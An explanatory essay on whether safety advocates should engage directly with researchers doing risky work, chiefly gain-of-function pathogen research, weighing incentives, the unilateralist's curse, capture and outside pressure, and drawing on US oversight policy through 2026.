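# Whether safety advocates should engage with the researchers they want to constrain

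## What the dispute is about

Safety advocates argue for limits, oversight or safeguards on scientific research that could do great harm if it went wrong. They disagree about how to treat the researchers who do this work. Some want to talk to the researchers, train them and write the rules with them. Others expect little from people whose careers depend on the research, and would rather go through lawmakers, funders or the press. Much of the recorded experience comes from biology, especially work on dangerous pathogens, but the same disagreement now divides critics of the companies that develop advanced AI.

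Suppose an advocate learns that a laboratory plans to identify mutations that would let a bird flu virus spread between mammals, and she thinks the work is too dangerous to do at all. The head of the laboratory has a five-year grant for the work and two doctoral students whose theses depend on it, and a rival group abroad may publish first. The dispute is about whether she should write to him or to the agency that funds him.

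Advocates have good reasons to write to the researcher directly. He knows what is in the freezer, can change a protocol next week, and may know of a safer way to get the same answer. But he also has an interest in concluding that his precautions are already good enough. The agency that funds him can stop the money, but it chose the project, and its staff may not want to admit that they chose badly. Biosafety advocates would prefer to put oversight of such experiments outside the department that funds them, which would take an act of Congress, as Reason (2025) noted. Federal funders also don't reach everyone. The consulting firm Gryphon Scientific estimated in 2023 that about a quarter of US research on human pathogens takes place in the private sector, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025).

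### The terms

Dual-use research is legitimate research whose results, methods or materials someone could also use to cause harm. *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research* (Musunuri, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of detailed protocols for engineering the virus that causes COVID-19. Publishing them let more laboratories join the search for treatments, but may also have helped a malicious or careless person make new variants.

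Much of biology is dual-use in this sense, so US officials worked with a narrower category, "dual-use research of concern". The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of biomedical research, applied the term to life science research if current knowledge gave reason to expect that someone could directly misapply its products to threaten public health and safety on a broad scale. In practice, when Musunuri and colleagues wrote, federally funded institutions had to assess only seven classes of experiment on 15 biological agents, which did not include the SARS virus or the related virus that causes COVID-19. For anything else, the government encouraged individual scientists to raise concerns voluntarily. Canada, by contrast, required an assessment from every institution that worked with pathogens or toxins, regardless of who funded the work.

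The term "gain-of-function research" causes the most confusion. To a geneticist, a gain of function is any mutation that gives an organism a new or stronger ability. Such mutations are common in nature, and scientists also produce them to learn what a gene does. According to the Congressional Research Service, the phrase entered public policy in 2011, during the argument over two NIH-funded projects on H5N1 bird flu, and from then on US policy used it only for studies of pathogens that could cause a pandemic. In this dispute it mostly means experiments that make a pathogen more transmissible or more virulent.

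Virologists object when outsiders confuse the broad meaning of "gain-of-function" with the narrow one. A literal ban on gain-of-function research would cover work on the harmless bacteria that drug makers use in production. Researchers writing in Think Global Health, a health policy publication, reviewed about 7,000 gain- and loss-of-function papers from two decades and found that most of the gain-of-function work involved neither the highest-risk pathogens nor the animal species most likely to infect people. An advocate who uses the phrase loosely therefore accuses many people who have done nothing risky, and gives virologists reason to doubt that she knows the field.

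The objection is right about the word, but it doesn't settle much about the small set of experiments that worry people. Even with a narrow definition, people can agree on what a laboratory did and still disagree on whether it was gain-of-function research. In one NIH-funded project at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, researchers put spike proteins, which a virus uses to attach to its host's cells, from eight coronaviruses into a bat coronavirus. The modified virus could infect human cells. Some critics argued that the US government's 2014 funding pause should have covered this work. Others answered that the original virus could infect human cells too, so the researchers had not enhanced its transmissibility. NIH reportedly concluded that the project did not meet the criteria.

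The official vocabulary changed again on July 20, 2026. In its Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research, the United States Government (2026) replaced its rules on dual-use research of concern and gave up their list of agents in favour of a category called "dangerous gain-of-function research". An experiment with a biological agent falls into the category if it meets two conditions. It must seek, achieve or run a substantial risk of one of seven outcomes:

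- a more harmful agent
- weaker immunity or less effective vaccines against it
- resistance to treatments or preventive drugs, or an ability to evade detection
- greater stability or easier spread
- a change in which hosts or tissues it infects
- a more susceptible host population
- the return of an eradicated or extinct agent

To fit the definition, research must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences". Federal agencies may not fund research that does. If a project might fit the definition, they may fund it only after an independent body has reviewed it and concluded that it does not.

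In *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), ASPR, the health department's preparedness office, presents the policy as a single, clear standard. Scientists on both sides of the older argument over such research doubt that. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long called for stricter control, thinks the policy could turn out too lax or too strict, and Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, believes its purpose is to chill all research on infectious disease. Both comments come from 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese feature on the policy. It also reports that about half of the 40 projects halted in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and responds to treatment, and this suggests that a loose definition can stop lower-risk research.

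Biosafety is protection against accidents, such as a worker infecting herself or a pathogen escaping through a faulty filter. Biosecurity is protection against deliberate misuse, such as the theft of a sample or the use of a published method to build a weapon. One experiment can raise both worries, and Musunuri and colleagues think misuse could be the more catastrophic. The difference matters to an advocate deciding whom to approach. The head of a laboratory has a personal interest in biosafety, since he and his staff would probably fall ill first. A stranger misusing his paper ten years later is a much more distant concern, and preventing that may mean leaving out the details that earn him credit.

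### What a bad incentive is

Researchers have a bad incentive when they gain from continuing risky work and other people would suffer most of the harm if it went wrong. In a university the gains are credit, grants, promotion and publishing before a rival does. In a company they include profit. An accident can harm people far beyond the laboratory, in the worst case throughout the world.

Some invented figures illustrate how wide the gap can be. Suppose a project has a one in 10,000 chance each year of starting an outbreak that would cost society $100 billion, which is an expected cost of $10 million a year. If the accident would cost the laboratory itself $20 million in closed buildings and lost careers, its own expected cost is $2,000 a year, so a $500,000 grant looks well worth having. For society, the project makes sense only if it brings the public more than $10 million a year in benefits.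 It might, because a better vaccine would also help people far beyond the laboratory. The research may therefore do more good than harm despite the bad incentive, but the person deciding has little personal reason to work out whether it does.

None of this implies bad intent. The head of the laboratory in the example may have gone into virology to prevent pandemics and may take every precaution he knows of. But he has spent years among colleagues who value the work, and a safeguard that delays a paper by six months would certainly set him back, while the accident it is meant to prevent would probably never happen anyway. Researchers with good intentions can also make a virus more transmissible by accident.

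The researchers whose work adds the most risk often gain the most from continuing it, so they have the least reason to listen to advocates or adopt safeguards unprompted. Some people conclude that talking to them is a waste of time. Others argue that advocates must talk to them anyway, because they add most of the risk and ignoring them changes nothing.

### Believing, influencing and sharing power

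Deciding whether to "work with" practitioners involves at least three questions: whether to believe what they say about the risk, whether to try to influence what they do, and whether to give them a say in the rules. An advocate can answer each one differently, but people often argue as if they were a single decision.

Part of the dispute is about how far advocates should believe what researchers tell them. Researchers know things that outsiders can't easily find out. Some laboratory incidents are never reported outside the institution where they happened, and no single US repository collects the rest, according to the Congressional Research Service. An advocate may therefore depend on the laboratory for facts while doubting the conclusions it draws from them. She might accept the laboratory head's account of how his ventilation works but reject his view that an escape is almost impossible.

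A safety advocate can try to influence a researcher without believing him, and may want to talk to him precisely because she thinks his risk estimate is badly wrong. Talking to him doesn't commit her to giving him a vote on what the rules will allow. A regulator who distrusts researchers' assurances may still reasonably want them present when the rules are written, since they will be the first to notice that a definition covers harmless tuberculosis work or misses something more dangerous.

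The 2026 policy gives different answers to the questions of belief, influence and power. The United States Government starts by taking the word of the scientist who leads a project, who must decide whether it meets the definition and attest to that in writing. The independent review body may audit up to a quarter of the attestations that a project falls outside the rules, and a researcher who deliberately makes a false one can lose federal life science funding for up to five years. To influence researchers, the government requires institutions to train them every year. It is more cautious about giving them power. Each institution's review panel needs at least five members who know the life sciences, but none may have a conflict of interest with the research under review. The lead scientist helps the panel write the risk assessment but has no vote on the outcome.

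Researchers can also have a say in the rules without having a vote. Before drafting a new biosafety policy, NIH held six regional listening sessions for researchers, biosafety professionals and members of the public, and set up a portal for written comments. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) then opened the draft to further public comment until October 19, though NIH still decides the final policy.

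### Engagement and outside pressure

Engagement means direct contact that aims to change what practitioners do. The simplest form is a conversation, perhaps about whether researchers could answer the same question with a weakened virus. Training reaches more people at once, and the United States Government (2024) listed education about biosafety, biosecurity and dual-use potential among the guiding principles of a policy it has since replaced. Advocates and practitioners can also jointly draft a safety standard, a written rule of practice that practitioners are expected or required to meet. The closest form is working alongside practitioners, as a biosafety officer does, or as an outsider might on an institution's review panel. The 2026 policy encourages institutions to include local community members on those panels.

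Outside pressure means trying to constrain practitioners through someone else. Funders can act fastest. For the 2014 pause, one NIH institute sent 18 letters to 14 institutions, identifying the projects it thought the pause covered. Lawmakers are slower but can reach private laboratories, which funding rules mostly don't cover. Suppliers can refuse an order. *Science* has reported new US rules on ordering synthetic DNA, in an article included in Homeland Security News Wire's roundup *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*. Advocates can also appeal to the public, as the campaign group Biosafety Now has done with weekly essays on risky virology since January 2024. Its essayist welcomed the new funding ban in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (Wain-Hobson, 2026).

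Journals can also constrain researchers, though only after the experiment is over. Only a minority of life science journals had written policies on dual-use risk when Musunuri and colleagues looked, and a scientist can now post a paper on a public server before any editor has read it. Still, they describe a 2014 case in which the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* left key gene sequences out of two papers on a new botulinum toxin, after its editors had consulted the papers' authors and several US government agencies.

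That case combined engagement with outside pressure. The authors took part in the discussion, and the editors could have refused to publish. The advocate in the bird flu example could try something similar by working out a safer protocol with the head of the laboratory and then asking the agency to make it a condition of the next grant. He may feel betrayed if the agency tells him about her second letter, so she would do well to tell him first.

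## The argument for engaging researchers with bad incentives

Some advocates give up on researchers they think they can't persuade. For example, in the comments under an online AI safety post called *some important insights about how to solve alignment will be dual use*, a reader suggested describing dangerous insights as "trade secrets", so that people who scoff at withholding research would take it more seriously. The reply was "I kinda gave up on reaching people who think like this", on the grounds that such people probably wouldn't be much help with the work that matters.

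Whoever wrote that was judging these people as possible helpers. The argument for engaging with them is about the harm they might do, which doesn't depend on whether they would ever help. It goes like this:

1. A few actors account for most of the risk.
2. Those actors have the worst incentives, because they gain most from carrying on and have least reason to adopt safeguards unprompted.
3. Advocates who ignore them reach only people who were already careful.
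4. So the largest part of the risk stays untouched, however well the advocates do with everyone else.

People who accept all this usually conclude that advocates must engage with the worst actors, even if the conversations are unpleasant and mostly fail.

### An accident example

In a hypothetical example, ten laboratories work with a dangerous virus. Eight are careful, and each has a 0.1% chance a year of letting it escape. The other two are careless, and each has a 2% chance. The expected number of escapes is 8 × 0.001 + 2 × 0.02 = 0.048 a year, or roughly one every 21 years. The two careless laboratories account for five-sixths of the expected escapes.

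| What the advocate achieves | Expected escapes a year (invented figures) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.048 |
| Halves the risk at all eight careful laboratories | 0.044 |
| Removes all risk at the eight careful laboratories | 0.040 |
| Cuts the risk at the two careless laboratories by a quarter | 0.038 |

A modest improvement at the careless laboratories therefore does more good than perfection at the other eight. It is also harder to achieve. Suppose the advocate has time for only one project, and the careful laboratories will certainly cooperate if she asks them to halve their risk. That would prevent 0.004 escapes a year. Cutting the careless laboratories' risk by a quarter would prevent 0.010, so approaching them is the better bet if it succeeds more than 40% of the time. (This assumes that both projects take the same effort and that a failed approach does no harm.)

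The result depends heavily on how much worse the careless laboratories are. If each had a 0.5% chance of an escape instead of 2%, cutting their risk by a quarter would prevent only 0.0025 escapes a year. The advocate should then help the careful laboratories, even if the careless ones were certain to listen. For the same two projects, a careless laboratory must be more than eight times as risky as a careful one before it can be the better target.

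### Whether the risk is concentrated

Nobody seems to have measured that ratio for real laboratories, and incident records are probably too patchy to allow it. An advocate who says that a few bad laboratories cause most of the risk is making a guess, though a reasonable one.

There is better evidence that risk is concentrated in certain kinds of experiment. Most gain-of-function work doesn't involve the highest-risk pathogens, so the pandemic risk comes from a small part of the field. That narrows down which laboratories an advocate should worry about, but it doesn't show which of them are careless. A scrupulous laboratory that makes bird flu spread between mammals may well add more risk than a sloppy one working on a pathogen that barely spreads. So the first premise could be true even if the riskiest researchers are not the reckless people the argument suggests.

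### Whether the riskiest actors have the worst incentives

Bad incentives better explain why researchers choose dangerous experiments than why they are careless. A striking result in a famous journal can make a career, and experiments that make a virus more dangerous often produce striking results. *What kinds of biosafety risks are associated with biotechnology research?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, says one harm of such work is that publishing it in *Science* or *Nature* gives other researchers a reason to take similar risks. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel, cited in the newsletter Thoughts in Between, also connects dangerous gain-of-function research with bad incentives in science.

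Careful laboratories submit to the same journals and apply to the same funders as careless ones. If they all face the same rewards, the rewards can't explain why one laboratory changes its filters on time and another doesn't. The cause might be too little money, technicians who leave after a year, or a head who is rarely in the building. An advocate can do more about those problems than about ambition. If she assumes that every careless laboratory has bad incentives, she may give up on one that would have welcomed her help.

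### Whether advocates reach only the careful

Voluntary safeguards tend to attract people who were already careful, a pattern called voluntary uptake bias. Suppose the advocate offers the ten invented laboratories a free course that halves the risk at any laboratory that takes it. Six of the careful laboratories sign up, but neither careless one does. She can truthfully report that 60% of laboratories took part, but expected escapes have fallen only from 0.048 to 0.045 a year, or about 6%. A compulsory rule that cut every laboratory's risk by only a tenth would have prevented more escapes.

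Careful laboratories sign up because they already do most of what the course teaches and probably employ someone whose job includes reading such invitations. A careless laboratory would have to spend money and admit to problems. This selection bias can also mislead advocates about their own methods, since experts who report that collaboration works may have worked mostly with willing partners.

The ecologist Garrett Hardin thought that appeals to conscience could be worse than ineffective. *The Tragedy of the Commons* (Hardin, 1968) describes a pasture that anyone may use. A herdsman who adds an animal keeps all the profit from it, while everyone who uses the pasture shares the cost of overgrazing, so each herdsman keeps adding animals until the grass is gone. Hardin's main subject was population growth, which he didn't believe anyone could control in the long run by asking people to have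 fewer children. People who ignored the request would have more children than those who followed it. If children take after their parents in this respect, through genes or upbringing, a smaller share of each generation will respond to the request. He said the same held whenever society asks someone who is exploiting a commons to hold back for the general good.

Laboratories pass on their attitudes to risk through the doctoral students they train. Suppose one laboratory head gives up a risky line of work after talking with an advocate, and another carries on. The second publishes more, wins the next grant and trains more students, who learn from him which precautions to regard as fussy and later run laboratories of their own. After 20 years, the field may contain fewer people like the first. This happens only if caution reduces a scientist's output or prestige, though. A serious accident could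 close the second laboratory, and a funder that insisted on good safety records would favor cautious scientists.

Hardin also objected to how the appeal affects the person who receives it. Officially, we tell him that a responsible citizen would hold back, but he may suspect that we'd think him a fool for standing aside while others help themselves. The laboratory head with a rival abroad is in that position. He could agree with everything the advocate says about bird flu and still see no reason why he should be the one to lose the paper.

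All this supports the third premise, though the premise is too strong. Advocates who ignore careless laboratories can still affect them by working with careful ones. Technicians change jobs and take their habits with them. If most laboratories in a field record their accidents, a journal editor may start asking the rest why they don't. These effects are slow and may be small.

### A publication example

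An accident can happen at any of the ten laboratories, and the expected harm is the sum of their risks. Publication is different, because a single paper could make a dangerous method public, and it would then make little difference how many other groups had kept it to themselves. Crawford, Adamson and Ladish are particularly concerned about ideas passing from biology researchers to terrorists or state weapons programmes, which may have trouble developing such ideas on their own.

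Suppose, again with invented figures, ten groups have found the same dangerous result. Nine each have a 5% chance of publishing it, and the tenth has a 60% chance. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody publishes is 0.95⁹ × 0.4, or about 25%, so the chance that at least one does is about 75%. An advocate who persuades all nine cautious groups to stay silent lowers the chance of publication to 60%. If she instead halves the tenth group's chance, she lowers it to about 56%.

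The example strongly supports approaching the tenth group, since winning over all nine of the others would be a remarkable achievement and would still reduce the risk of publication by less. But she can't concentrate on the tenth group alone either. Each of the other nine poses a fairly small risk, but it takes only one to publish, so even if she silenced the tenth group completely, there would still be a 37% chance that one of the others published.

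In practice the groups also watch each other. If the nine announce that they are holding back, the tenth may feel ashamed, or it may notice that it no longer has competition for the discovery. The 60% figure could therefore rise or fall, and the advocate might have to talk to the group to learn which.

### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that a single actor can cause harm even when nobody involved is selfish or careless. They imagine several people, any of whom could start a project that would affect everyone. Each wants to go ahead only if the project would do more good than harm. Nobody knows its true value, V, so each person estimates it as V plus a random error and acts if the estimate is above zero.

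If F is the cumulative distribution function of the errors, one person goes ahead with a harmful project with probability 1 − F(−V). With N people making independent estimates, the probability that at least one of them goes ahead is

P = 1 − F(−V)ᴺ

If a project's true value is −1 and people's estimates of it have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, someone deciding alone will go ahead about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one person goes ahead rises to about 50% with four people and 82% with ten. The average estimate may be accurate, but the most optimistic person decides what happens, and that person is likely to be more optimistic in a bigger group. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. One of their historical examples is Thomas Austin, an Australian grazier. Many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia, but Austin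 imported a dozen or two in 1859, reportedly saying that a few "could do little harm". They multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

The unilateralist's curse partly supports the argument for engagement, because it explains why an advocate can persuade most of a field and still achieve very little. But it doesn't support the premise that researchers have bad incentives. Everyone in the model is trying to serve the common good, and the damage is done by someone who honestly overestimates the value of acting.

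Bad incentives make the problem worse. Suppose one of the four people in the model would gain from the project, and this makes it look a full point better to him than his evidence justifies. His chance of going ahead rises from 16% to 50%, and the chance that somebody does rises from 50% to about 70%. He is now the obvious person to talk to. But if he dropped out, there would be a 40% chance that at least one of the other three, who gain nothing, would go ahead.

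The unilateralist's curse also applies to people who want to stop things. Bostrom and colleagues point out that if any one of several people can block a project, the most pessimistic of them will decide, and too many good projects will fail. If four reviewers each have a veto over a project worth +1, the chance that at least one of them wrongly blocks it is about 50%. Advocates who want to give every critic a veto over research should take this as seriously as the original version of the curse.

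Critics of the unilateralist's curse have argued that acting alone usually turns out well. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* emphasizes an admission by Bostrom and colleagues that history doesn't clearly favour their advice to defer more to the group, since a lot of progress came from people whom their contemporaries wanted to stop. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people in the past had other strong reasons to conform, such as the authority of the Church, and the curse may usefully have counteracted them. Scientists now win honours for being original and first, so the pressure to conform is weaker. That seems right about science, though it is a claim about the general climate and would be hard to test.

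In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) accepted the model but thought that institutions often deal with the problem already. A chemist whose software finds a promising malaria drug should pass it on even if the software also predicts side effects, because many later stages of testing exist to catch them. Armstrong worried more about rare disasters, badly regulated fields and new technologies, where nobody later in the process will catch the mistake. He thought flu gain-of-function research carried this kind of risk. When critics challenged the researchers, they cited internal reviews, reviewers whose priorities were close to their own and general arguments for the pursuit of knowledge. Armstrong didn't blame them for defending their work, which he called natural in a competitive field. But he saw no reason to think that these ordinary checks were adequate for a small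 chance of an enormous disaster.

### Three causes of risky conduct

An advocate needs some idea of why a researcher is taking a risk before she decides how to approach him. He may not know about the risk, he may know but gain too much from the work to stop, or he may have thought about it and honestly concluded that the research is worth doing. The argument for engagement is mostly about incentives, but advocates will encounter all three causes, and each needs a different response.

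Ignorance is the easiest to deal with, and it affects capable people. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos, Invernizzi and colleagues, 2022) discusses the misuse of software meant to find new medicines. The researchers normally built models that predict whether a drug will be toxic. In a passage quoted by Tech Policy Press in *Researchers Warn AI for Drug Discovery Could Make Biochemical Weapons*, they admitted that they "had not considered" that someone could use the same methods to design poisons. They began to think about it after a Swiss institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons invited them to discuss security at a conference, and nobody had to overcome any resistance. Education suits cases like this, although whether it changes what people do in the laboratory is a separate question.

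If a researcher takes risks because of his incentives, more information won't help much, because he already understands the risk. He needs to know that he won't lose by being careful. Suppose a safeguard delays a project by six months. A laboratory that adopts it alone loses the race to its competitor, but if both must adopt it, neither gains on the other. A researcher may therefore support a safety standard that also binds his rivals, even if he would never have adopted it alone. Hardin recommended something like this for the commons, which he called "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon". Some virologists have asked for a common standard themselves. In *Nature* in 2025, Melanie Ott and two colleagues called for international guidelines on viral biosafety, though Wain-Hobson, in *More dodging and deflecting*, was plainly unimpressed.

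Even a common standard has limits. It removes the fear of losing to a competitor, but a company that saves money by skipping a safeguard will keep skipping it whatever its competitors do, unless it faces inspections or a bill large enough to matter if something goes wrong. The standard also has to cover the relevant competitors. Bostrom and colleagues note that deferring to national laws may only move the curse to the level of countries, since the country most enthusiastic about a project is the one most likely to permit it. If the rival laboratory is abroad and no rule covers it, the laboratory head's complaint still stands.

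Sincere disagreement is harder to deal with than ignorance or bad incentives. Many virologists believe that gain-of-function experiments help the world prepare for pandemics. *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate*, in The New Atlantis, describes critics, some of them microbiologists, who doubt that the knowledge is worth the risk. A researcher who believes in the benefits may know every statistic the advocate knows, and might continue the experiment even if it did nothing for his career.

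A safety advocate can still argue with a researcher who has bad incentives, and the unilateralist's curse gives her one good argument. If several other groups could have done the experiment and chose not to, he should ask why. Bostrom and colleagues calculated how cautious he should be, using a version of their model in which the project's true value and the errors in people's estimates both have a standard deviation of 1. If two people could act, each should go ahead only if they estimate the project's value at more than 0.54. With four people, the threshold is 1. He can accept this without believing that he is biased, because the most enthusiastic of four honest people is probably too enthusiastic.

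The researcher may not be convinced. Bostrom and colleagues accept that people often still disagree after they have shared all the obvious facts and talked them through. Someone then needs the authority to decide, and the researcher has to, in their words, "comply in action, defy in thought". They discuss a vote among everyone able to carry out the project, but note that people who thought the work was a bad idea may never have learned to do it, so the vote would leave out many of those most likely to say no. A panel made up only of practitioners would have the same problem.

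A researcher's reasons for opposing a safeguard are often mixed, and he may not know how far his career has shaped his opinions. An advocate can learn something by asking whether he would accept the safeguard if his main rival had to accept it too. If he says yes, a common rule may be enough. If he says that nobody should have to adopt it because the danger is imaginary, she needs better evidence or someone with the power to overrule him.

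### Reaching someone and talking to him

If its premises hold, the argument shows that somebody must change what the riskiest actors do, but not that conversation is the way to do it. In the accident example, the result is the same whether the careless laboratories cut their risk by a quarter because an advocate persuaded them or because an inspector threatened to close them.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that talking to the two careless laboratories has a 30% chance of producing that cut and a campaign for inspections has a 50% chance. On average, the conversations would prevent 0.003 escapes a year, the campaign 0.005, and helping the careful laboratories 0.004. By the argument's own reasoning, the advocate should therefore campaign, and if she can't do that, she should help the careful laboratories before she tries talking to the careless ones.

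The premise about incentives makes this outcome more likely. It is meant to explain why the worst actors won't improve unprompted, but a researcher who gains a lot from risky work also has strong reasons to resist persuasion. The worse an advocate thinks someone's incentives are, the less she should expect from talking to him. She should look instead for a funder, regulator or supplier who can change those incentives. She might also do better with his doctoral students, who have less invested in the work and may eventually run their own laboratories.

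Talking can still be part of such a plan, because the staff of a careless laboratory know which safeguards people skip when they are rushed and which rules they could satisfy on paper without changing what they do. The case for relying mainly on conversation is strongest where no one has authority over the researcher, as with a private company that no funding rule covers, or a technology too new to have a regulator. The advocate in the bird flu example can ask an agency to stop the grant of the laboratory head in her own country. His rival abroad doesn't depend on that agency, so unless the rival's own government gets involved, she may be able to do no more than write to the rival.

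## The objections, and the case for outside pressure

The calculations so far have assumed that an advocate loses only time when a conversation fails. Critics of engagement think the harm can be much greater. She may gradually adopt the researchers' point of view, or make dangerous work look respectable. And while she is busy with friendly meetings, nobody may be pressing for a law that would have worked better.

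### Capture

Capture happens when an advocate or regulator comes to serve the interests of the people she set out to restrain. It can happen without bribery, because an advocate who wants to influence a laboratory needs its head to keep answering her emails. In 2023, a US government employee who worked on oversight of dual-use research advised newcomers to use diplomatic language and make sure that people would want them back at the next meeting. Anyone who wants influence should probably do this. But after ten years of doing so, an advocate may have stopped raising the objections that annoy her hosts, and may share their sense of which worries are naive.

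This kind of relationship can produce a whole policy. Sam Weiss Evans's *When All Research Is Dual Use* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2022) discusses a 1985 presidential directive that exempts fundamental research from security oversight unless the government classifies it. Evans thinks the directive has lasted so long because universities and the government negotiated it on an equal footing. A critic of engagement would notice that the universities got freedom from oversight out of the negotiation. Evans wants the government to re-examine the directive, but he hopes for another negotiated bargain, this time including industry and civil society, and says he isn't inviting more regulation.

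If critics stay away from meetings, however, officials will hear only from practitioners, who will then find it easier to capture them. An advocate who attends can make herself harder to capture by taking her salary from someone with no stake in the research and writing down before the first meeting what would make her walk out. She can also ask a colleague who has never met the researchers to judge whether the talks are achieving anything. These precautions are harder to arrange for an advocate employed by the company doing the research, which is partly why people argue about safety jobs inside AI companies.

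### Lending respectability

Suppose the head of the bird flu laboratory invites the advocate to join its review panel. She accepts, and gets the filters replaced and the staff retrained. A year later a reporter asks about the experiment, and the university answers that one of its best-known critics helps to oversee it. By joining, she has made it easier to continue work she thought should stop.

Her position looks worse in light of one argument in research ethics, which holds that dual-use research of concern may be unethical for as long as adequate oversight is missing. The argument is that the public bears most of the risk and never agreed to it, so someone independent should decide on its behalf whether the benefits justify the danger. Until someone does, even a careful laboratory shouldn't go ahead. King's College London's *Have hybrid coronaviruses already been made* calls the current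 approach to preventing high-risk pathogen research "piecemeal and reactive", and says it doesn't encourage public debate about whether the benefits outweigh the risks. An advocate who accepts this argument may feel that by improving the filters she has conceded the main point.

Scientists might offer to oversee their own research. The German Ethics Council recommended national legislation on dual-use research of concern, while the country's national academy of sciences backed a partly competing plan. *The dual use of research ethics committees* (2018) argues against relying on the profession because self-governance "falls short in preserving biosecurity".

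The ethical argument depends heavily on what counts as adequate. A demanding enough standard would forbid nearly all work on dangerous pathogens, including work on vaccines. The argument is now weaker when applied to federally funded research in the US, because the 2026 policy requires an independent review of any project that might fit its definition, but it remains strong for private laboratories. Advocates can also tell researchers that their work will be easier to defend in public if someone outside the laboratory has approved it.

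To protect her reputation, she can join the panel on the condition that she can keep saying publicly that the experiment shouldn't happen. If the university refuses, she should probably decline. A little-known advocate has less to worry about, since her presence on the panel wouldn't reassure anybody.

### Talk without a threat

Evans observes that most researchers have no incentive to take part in conversations about security. A laboratory head can be charming for years without changing anything. Critics of engagement conclude that talking to researchers works only if they will face consequences when it fails.

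This seems right about researchers who already understand the risk. But according to WHO's *Questions and answers on governing dual-use research* (2026), many may not fully recognise when their work could be misused, and an explanation may be enough for them.

Even a real threat of legislation may not persuade an individual laboratory to adopt a safeguard. Suppose the safeguard costs $100,000, and a strict new law would cost each laboratory $1 million. A laboratory head could expect to save money by adopting the safeguard if doing so made the law more than ten percentage points less likely. But he runs one laboratory among perhaps 50, and lawmakers will hardly notice what he does, so he may leave it to others to adopt the safeguard. The threat should therefore work better on a university or professional society that can bind many laboratories.

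To influence a laboratory head, an advocate needs help from somebody who can withhold something the laboratory head wants, such as a grant or a publication. Journals are at least discussing how they might use that power. The World Health Organization's *Governance of dual-use research* records that the organization met publishers and editors in September 2025 to review how they identify and manage risky papers, including through declarations by authors.

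Threats can also make researchers hide things. The government employee who advised diplomacy described death threats against scientists and the publication of their personal details. The employee had also heard of an institution that wouldn't communicate in writing for fear of a summons from Congress, and of people who thought public scrutiny was ruining their hard work to get scientists to report bad results. These accounts are second-hand, but the incentive is easy to understand. A laboratory has good reason to report an accident if reporting leads to an inspection and hiding it means losing the grant, but it has good reason to keep quiet if it expects a public scandal whenever it reports anything.

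### Spreading dangerous ideas

An advocate who explains how someone could misuse an experiment may give a listener an idea he didn't have. Crawford and colleagues point out that biosecurity researchers are often better educated or more creative than most people who want to do harm, and probably outnumber them. They are therefore likely to think of more attacks. A careless colleague might also try out an idea he would never have had himself.

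The drug discovery researchers who had never considered misuse show how this can happen. Evans recounts that they changed their software to look for toxicity instead of avoiding it, and in under six hours it generated 40,000 probably lethal molecules, including the nerve agent VX. They gave their field a useful warning by publishing a paper on this, but they also told everyone else that the method worked.

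An advocate can reduce the danger by choosing her audience. Crawford and colleagues think that telling one key researcher about an idea can sometimes achieve nearly all the benefit of sharing it while avoiding most of the risk. She can also teach people to ask who else could use a method, without supplying an answer. Saying nothing is also risky, because other laboratories may start the same work without knowing that they need better containment. Suppression can also backfire. More people probably learned that the smallpox genome is public through efforts to suppress it than by looking for it.

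This objection is stronger against outside pressure than against engagement. An advocate talking privately with a virologist can be vague about the worst possibilities, since the virologist will work them out. A campaigner has to explain to lawmakers and newspaper readers why an experiment is dangerous, and she can't choose who reads her explanation.

### Limited time

Winning researchers' trust is slow, while a law would bind all of them on the same day. Suppose an advocate needs 200 hours to win the trust of each laboratory head. She can reach ten in a year of 2,000 working hours, so a field of 50 will take her five years, and some of the first will have retired by then.

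But a campaign for a law takes much of the same work. In comments on the essay by Crawford and colleagues, Gregory Lewis, who works on biosecurity, wrote that reformers can seldom carry out a policy themselves, so they need support from scientists, industry and governments. These groups have little attention to spare and long-standing conflicts with each other. He thought good ideas were usually adopted by introducing them to the relevant experts and building a coalition. He had three degrees and about five years in medicine and public health, but still had less experience than most people at the expert meetings he attended.

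A hasty campaign can also make later ones harder. Crawford and colleagues call this "idea inoculation": people who first hear a bad version of a good idea may dismiss it when somebody presents it properly. Still, Lewis was describing how insiders get things done, and governments sometimes act without them. The US adopted its 2026 policy without winning over specialists such as Gigi Gronvall.

### Regulating laboratories like banks

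Readers of the government employee's advice argued about whether governments should regulate dangerous pathogen research as they regulate finance. One commenter, a self-described outsider, was shocked by how little regulation there was. Most US safeguards applied only to researchers who wanted federal money, whereas carmakers and airlines must obey the rules whoever pays for their work.

The outsider listed the pressures on financial firms. Regulators monitor electronic communications, demand quarterly reports and place their own staff inside firms. Firms must have risk management and compliance departments, train all their employees, buy insurance and check their customers for signs of money laundering. Governments control some key areas directly and have set up new agencies with broad powers to punish misconduct. They also give "voluntary" advice that every firm follows, because ignoring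 it is legally risky. Whistleblowers can win millions of dollars, while offenders face billion-dollar fines, decades in prison and lifetime bans from the industry. Firms that make mistakes also tend to lose a lot of money. The outsider thought few if any of these tools applied to gain-of-function research.

The government employee agreed that the field needed legal regulation, but said it would take a lot of work to capture the risk without shutting down a whole area of science. Another commenter, here called the critic, thought the comparison with banking was misleading. In the critic's view, banks tolerate heavy regulation because banking is profitable. People don't do gain-of-function research for profit, so they would leave if they faced enormous fines, prison and constant scrutiny, and the rules would amount to a ban. The critic asked how anyone would motivate scientists who already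 felt beleaguered, and suggested rewarding discoveries that help against pandemics at the lowest possible risk.

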